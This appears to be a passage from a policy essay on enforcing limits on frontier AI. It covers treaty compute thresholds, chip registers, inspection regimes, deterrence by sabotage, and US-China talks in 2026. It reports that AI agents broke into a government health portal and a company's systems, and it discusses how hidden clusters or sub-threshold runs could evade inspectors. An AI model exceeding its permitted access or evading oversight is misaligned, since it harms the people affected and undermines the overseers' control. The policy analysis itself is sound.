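In a review of its own conduct published that April, the Federal Reserve blamed the bank's managers first, but it also found that supervisors had not fully appreciated how vulnerable the bank was as it grew, and had not done enough to make it fix the problems they found quickly. When the bank collapsed, it had 31 open findings from supervisors, about three times as many as similar banks. The Fed also criticised a policy change that had lowered requirements for banks of this size and encouraged less assertive supervision. Tarullo suggests that supervision may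 have been a convenient target for blame that spring. The Fed was also judging itself, which is a self-review threat, but GAO examined the failure separately and also found that supervisors had been too slow to escalate.

The supervisors in California had powers and the access that Wills wants for AI, but they were still preparing an enforcement action when the bank failed. They had no set point at which they had to move from requests to orders. This matters for the AI Office, which prefers dialogue and may hesitate to confront an American company. A supervisor's understanding of an AI developer can also become outdated faster than its understanding of a bank, since one new model may change the risk within weeks.

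Legislators could stop a supervisor from waiting indefinitely while leaving it most of its discretion. If a developer had not corrected a serious fault within, say, 60 days, the supervisor would have to restrict the model or publish its reasons for not doing so.

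## An international inspectorate: proposals for enforcement between states

A national supervisor with every power Wills recommends would still have no authority over developers in other countries. VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel* reports that Australia has said an OpenAI agent broke into a government health data portal. Australian officials can demand an explanation or try to keep OpenAI's products out of the country, but they can't inspect the company's computers in the United States or stop it from training another model.

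The governments of the United States and China are the two best able to enforce a rule abroad. They also have most of the world's frontier developers on their territory, and each wants its own companies to win. An international overseer would therefore need the support of two governments that have a stake in its findings.

### A draft treaty against superintelligence

Aaron Scher, David Abecassis, Peter Barnett and Brian Abeyta of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, an American non-profit, published an unusually detailed proposal in November 2025, *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*. Scher, Abecassis and colleagues also published a summary under the same title in the 2026 conference proceedings of the International Association for Safe and Ethical AI. The summary refers readers to the 2025 text for the treaty's articles.

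By "superintelligence" they mean AI substantially smarter than humans at every mental task, whereas the White House now uses the term for AI in general. They fear that such a system would escape human control and kill everyone, and they argue that even a 10 per cent chance of this would justify a halt lasting decades. Their treaty would limit training by the number of computing operations:

| Operations used in training | Rule |
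|---|---|
| Below 10²² | No approval needed |
| 10²² to 10²⁴ | Inspectors must approve the run beforehand and may monitor it |
| Above 10²⁴ | Banned |
| Further training of an existing model, above 10²³ | Banned |

The ban would start at a tenth of the EU's threshold for systemic risk and a hundredth of the FRONTIER Act's. OpenAI's GPT-4, released in 2023, took about 20 times as much computing to train as the treaty would allow. People could keep using existing models, and the treaty's technical body could make exceptions for work such as medical technology and self-driving cars. Scher and colleagues would prefer to limit what models can do, but nobody can reliably predict a model's abilities before training it. They describe their numbers as best guesses.

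A fixed limit would also weaken as training methods improve. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the computing needed for a given level of ability falls by two thirds each year. At that rate, in less than three years a training run at the limit could produce a model as capable as GPT-4. They therefore want to ban research into better training methods too, though they admit that restricting research is normally a bad idea.

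### Finding the chips

Frontier training takes thousands of specialised chips, which only a few companies can make. Under the treaty, each government would have 120 days to find every chip cluster on its territory with more computing power than 16 H100s (a widely used Nvidia chip) and bring it under monitoring in a declared facility. Sixteen H100s cost about $500,000 in 2025, so few hobbyists would be affected. Large data centres could stay in place and remain privately owned. Owners of smaller clusters might have to move their chips into a monitored centre and use them remotely.

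Governments would update their registers of chips every 90 days and give 14 days' notice before moving any. Broken chips would stay on the register until they were destroyed under supervision.

The 2025 text explains the choice of 16. A cluster of that size could reach 10²² operations in about a week, but would need two years to reach 10²⁴. A cluster of 16 is also far smaller than any that inspectors could be sure of finding. Scher and colleagues think intelligence agencies could probably locate data centres with about 10,000 H100s. They are unsure about 1,000, and expect the search to become quite difficult below 100. On their figures, a hidden cluster of 1,000 chips could complete a run at the treaty's limit in about 12 days.

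Sales records, interviews with data-centre engineers and police searches would reveal many small clusters owned by companies. They are much less likely to expose a cheating government, because it controls the police who carry out the searches. To catch governments, the treaty relies on foreign intelligence, whistleblowers and "challenge inspections", which one country demands of another at short notice.

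### Who inspects and who decides

The technical body, led by a director-general, would monitor training and chips. An Executive Council above it, initially consisting of only the United States and China, would fund the body, appoint the director-general, and have the power to recall them.

Before a run of between 10²² and 10²⁴ operations, the developer's government would have to give the body access to all the training code and data. An American and a Chinese inspector would then both have to approve the run in writing at the site. The technical body could also order a pause if monitoring revealed worrying behaviour.

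Each Council member could veto the technical body's decisions, and the Council would need consensus for any active step of its own. A single member could therefore prevent a training run from starting, which is the cautious result, but could also cancel an order to pause a run already under way. An order to stop an American run would stand only if the United States accepted it.

Challenge inspections have the same problem. The Council approves them, and Article III taken alone would let either member block an inspection of its own sites. Scher and colleagues modelled these inspections on the Chemical Weapons Convention, under which an inspection goes ahead unless three quarters of the executive council votes to stop it. The equivalent for a two-member Council would be to let every inspection proceed unless both members objected.

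The inspectors would also come from each country's main competitor. Like a rival company, a rival state has a reason to refuse harmless runs and to learn what it can from the code. The treaty forbids inspectors to remove storage devices, but they can remember what they read. Scher and colleagues accept that verification could leak sensitive information and that the treaty would give up the American lead in AI, but they still think this is better than a race.

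A government that discovered a run above the limits would have to halt and report it, and the run could resume only with the technical body's approval. If a state refused to comply, the others would start with diplomacy and economic sanctions and could escalate to disrupting its AI work, for instance by disabling its chips. The United States and China could probably force a small country to comply. If one of them broke the treaty, the Council could not act against it without that country's consent, and the other would have to decide alone how to respond.

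### Belfield's agency for AI

In *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2024), Haydn Belfield, then a researcher at Cambridge, proposes an agency that would allow frontier training and make it safer. He modeled his proposal on the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which checks that states don't divert nuclear material to weapons, and the Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT), in which most states promise not to acquire nuclear weapons.

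Each country would first regulate its own developers. Developers would notify their government of large training runs, later submit risk assessments, and might eventually need approval to train or release a model. An International AI Agency would set common safeguards and monitor whether countries applied them. It would begin with tests by national AI safety institutes and only later try inspecting data centres.

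Countries would have an incentive to comply because they could import the most advanced chips only if the agency had certified their regulation. Few countries could replace the imports they lost. Belfield points out that many steps in the chip supply chain have only one to three companies, whereas each type of controlled nuclear equipment has between 6 and 59 manufacturers worldwide.

This incentive would work better on importers than on the countries that design and make the chips, since the United States could hardly lose access to its own. In 2026 Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said that Chinese orders for Nvidia's H200 had been sparse because China was trying to build its own supply, though he thought it was probably many years behind (TechRadar's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI*). If China succeeds, the incentive will no longer work on the country where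 it matters most.

Belfield also suggests that the United States and its allies could train frontier models together, in partnership with companies. This joint project would replace competing commercial ones, and more countries would supervise it and share its benefits. But the agency would have to inspect a project owned by its most powerful members. The agency would also have to both promote access to AI and police it, a conflict the EU's AI Office already has.

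His route is more gradual than Scher and colleagues' and would require governments to give up much less at the start, but its early steps are easy to reverse. One of his starting points was President Biden's 2023 executive order, which required developers to report the largest training runs. Trump revoked it in January 2025.

### What the IAEA can do by itself

The IAEA's inspectors can count nuclear material, seal containers, install cameras and take samples at sites covered by a state's agreement with the agency. If they find a breach, the agency's 35-country Board of Governors can call on the state to correct it. The Board can also withdraw the agency's technical help and have the state's membership privileges suspended.

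The International Atomic Energy Agency can't impose trade sanctions or use force. Under its statute, its Board of Governors reports a breach to the UN Security Council, which can order every country to apply sanctions. The Board found Iran in breach of its obligations in September 2005, and the Council first imposed sanctions in December 2006. The Board reported North Korea in 1993, but the Council imposed broad sanctions only after the country tested a nuclear weapon in 2006. Even in the 15 months that the Iran case took, an AI developer could train and replace several models.

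Any of the five permanent members of the Security Council (the United States, China, Russia, Britain and France) can veto sanctions. If an AI agency referred a breach by an American or Chinese developer to the Council, the Council could therefore impose sanctions only if the developer's own government allowed it. Britain and France could also use their vetoes to protect developers.

The NPT also treats these five countries, which already had nuclear weapons when states negotiated the treaty, differently from all others. They don't have to open their weapons programmes to the IAEA, though they voluntarily let it inspect some civilian sites. An AI agency that copied this division would have its strongest powers in countries without frontier developers.

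An AI agency could usefully copy the Board's voting rules. No country has a veto on the Board, so it can declare a breach even when a permanent member of the Security Council objects. The Executive Council that Scher and colleagues propose is closer to the Security Council, because its two members would each have a veto, although they say it emulates the Board. Other governments could cite a published finding against an American developer when deciding whether to allow its model in their markets, even though the finding would not bring UN sanctions.

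### One project under one board

Governments could also avoid having to inspect rival developers by merging them. *Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project* (Hastings-Woodhouse, 2025) examines how the US government could run a single project to build artificial general intelligence (AI that matches or exceeds people in every mental field). It takes no position on whether the government should do so.

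Congress would authorize a board of technical experts to approve or reject decisions such as training a new model or giving an AI system wider permissions. At each checkpoint, the project's staff would have to show that it was safe to continue. Both leaders and technical staff could trigger an emergency pause. The team estimating the risks would be separate from the people managing them.

Reports would go to the board at regular intervals, after each large increase in computing, and whenever a model showed one of a list of dangerous abilities. For emergencies, Hastings-Woodhouse suggests copying CRITIC, a US system for urgent intelligence. In its first year, CRITIC cut the time critical news took to reach the White House from nine and a half hours to under one hour.

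The case for such a project is that the board could see models in training and halt them, powers that outside overseers have rarely had. American companies would no longer have a reason to launch early to beat one another, and guards and inspectors would have fewer sites to cover.

But the government would be developer, customer and overseer at once. A board member who voted to stop would be slowing the country's own attempt to beat China, possibly without being allowed to tell the public why. The Atomic Energy Commission, which built America's nuclear weapons, also promoted and regulated civilian nuclear power. Critics said it regulated too leniently, and in 1974 Congress split it up and gave reactor licensing to the new Nuclear Regulatory Commission.

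A law could reduce this conflict by giving board members fixed terms and requiring them to report to Congress, but the government would still own the project they judged. The government might also find nobody to check the board's work, because a monopoly on frontier AI would leave few outside experts with experience of comparable models. Belfield's version, which includes allies, would at least give other governments a way to object.

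### Deterrence by rival states

In *Superintelligence Strategy*, Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025) propose that rival states restrain one another with the threat of sabotage. They call this Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, after the nuclear doctrine of mutual assured destruction. If one country seemed close to gaining dominance through AI, another could disrupt its training runs with a cyberattack, cut the power to its data centres, or in the extreme case bomb them. Each country would expect such an attack and so would not try to gain dominance.

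This arrangement needs no treaty and no inspector that both sides trust. It is also the only one here that could restrain the United States or China without that country's consent, and governments already have many of the tools it requires.

The best reply is that a state has to be able to recognise a bid for dominance. Suppose, with invented numbers, that 10 of a rival's 200 large AI projects are such bids. Intelligence analysts correctly flag eight of them, but also flag a tenth of the 190 harmless projects, or 19. About 30 per cent of the 27 flagged projects are real threats. A state that attacked them all would mostly hit harmless targets in a country with nuclear weapons.

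Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang want states to make clear in advance which AI projects they would attack, and to build data centres away from cities. These measures would prevent some mistakes and save lives, but sabotaging a competitor would still help the attacker's own AI programme. The victim could therefore reasonably conclude that safety was a pretext and hide its next project better.

Attacks can also end inspections. Israel and the United States bombed Iranian nuclear sites in June 2025, and Iran suspended cooperation with the IAEA the following month. Inspectors then knew less about what remained of Iran's nuclear programme.

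One of the three, Alexandr Wang, is now chief AI officer at Meta, which could benefit if governments sabotaged its foreign competitors and could lose if a foreign government sabotaged it. On 22 November 2026 he published an essay warning that people could lose control of superintelligence, according to VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI*.

### What inspectors can count

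Inspectors can estimate how much computation a training run used from the number of chips, their speed and how long they ran, without needing to understand the model. Belfield mentions a method that reveals even less about the work, in which an auditor sends cryptographic challenges to randomly chosen chips. A chip that fails to answer in time may be busy with an undeclared run.

Self-improvement, in which AI systems speed up the research that produces their successors, is much harder to detect. An AI system doing research does much of its work by running an existing model, which Scher and colleagues' treaty allows, and many of its experiments can be small. By their figures, 10,000 H100s could complete about 85 training runs a day, each just under 10²² operations and so below the level that needs approval. The ban on research might still cover those runs, but inspectors would have to judge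 their purpose.

The rate of progress is even harder to measure. Suppose two laboratories each keep 10,000 chips fully in use. In one, AI agents find a training method that halves the cost of the next model, while the other finds nothing. Both use about the same amount of electricity and perform about as many operations, so an inspector measuring these would see no difference.

Scher and colleagues would therefore watch people as well as chips. They estimate that only thousands or tens of thousands of people have the skills to do this research, few enough for governments to interview and for whistleblower programmes to reach. Inspectors would also check approved training runs for unfamiliar techniques, which would be evidence of banned research. Watching people is sensible while they do most of the work. If AI agents take over more of it, fewer people will know enough to report a breach.

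They also acknowledge that controls on training are no longer enough once a developer has an AI that can substantially automate AI research. Inspectors would then also have to control how people use existing models, which would be much more intrusive.

Developers hold the best evidence of AI self-improvement. Someone with access like METR's could examine how much research the AI does unaided, how quickly experiments succeed, and how far internal models are ahead of public ones. National supervisors could collect this information in a common form and let foreign inspectors check samples of it. But a rival could use the information to work out how far ahead or behind it was, so governments would probably resist sharing it.

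Better hardware may help with the counting. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that it would take two to five years to develop chips that can report or restrict their own use and resist tampering by a state. Until then, they expect inspectors to need continuing physical access to the chips.

### The US–China dialogue in December 2026

At a summit in Beijing in May 2026, the United States and China agreed to hold new talks on AI safety (Chow, *Renewed US-China AI dialogue serves US security interests*, 2026). In September they established a formal dialogue to "exchange views on risks and benefits" and promised a channel for reporting AI incidents to each other. The White House said the next exchange would take place by November, and China's State Council said it would be in November (ChinaTechNews.com, *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI*, 2026).

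Bessent added on 10 November that he expected the two sides to share good practice for testing advanced models before release, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) reported that a week later, public statements still did not explain who would staff the incident channel or what would happen after an alert.

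Trump and Xi Jinping met in Shenzhen on 19 November. The Chinese state newspaper Global Times reported in *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-US relations* (2026) that Xi called for closer coordination against AI's safety risks and said that AI must always remain under human control. Bessent later told CNBC that the two presidents had agreed that humans should always be involved in military decisions. VOA found no mention of this agreement in any written statement from the talks, and neither government has publicly explained how it would check the other's compliance.

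Three days before the meeting, the US Commerce Department had restricted remote access to certain advanced chips, and China objected. Chip controls could be the beginning of a monitoring system like Belfield's, but China has little reason to see them that way while only the United States decides who gets the chips.

By early December, neither government appeared to have announced that the dialogue had held its November session or that the channel was working. Trump and Xi were due to meet again in Miami on 14 and 15 December. AI regulation was on the agenda, according to a South China Morning Post report cited in *Trump-Xi-Gipfel in Miami* (2026), an article on a German investors' website.

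All this falls far short of the global cooperation Amodei called for. Neither country can inspect the other's developers, and nothing announced so far would require either to stop a model. But it resembles the first stage of Scher and colleagues' plan, which begins with transparency and confidence-building measures. Chris McGuire, a former National Security Council official, thinks the September agreement may already be close to the most that relations between the two countries allow. Trump has declared that the United States opposes "any form of globalist regulation" of AI, according to VOA.

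An incident channel could still prevent a dangerous misunderstanding. If an American company's agents broke into a Chinese hospital's computers, a prompt warning might persuade Beijing that it was an accident rather than an attack. But the US government can only pass on what it knows. Paul Triolo, a specialist in Chinese technology policy, told VOA that both countries would first need to require their main AI companies to report serious incidents, and then agree on how serious an incident must be before one government warns the other. In December the United States still had no federal law requiring such reports. OpenAI itself had needed a week to link the Hugging Face attack to its own agents.
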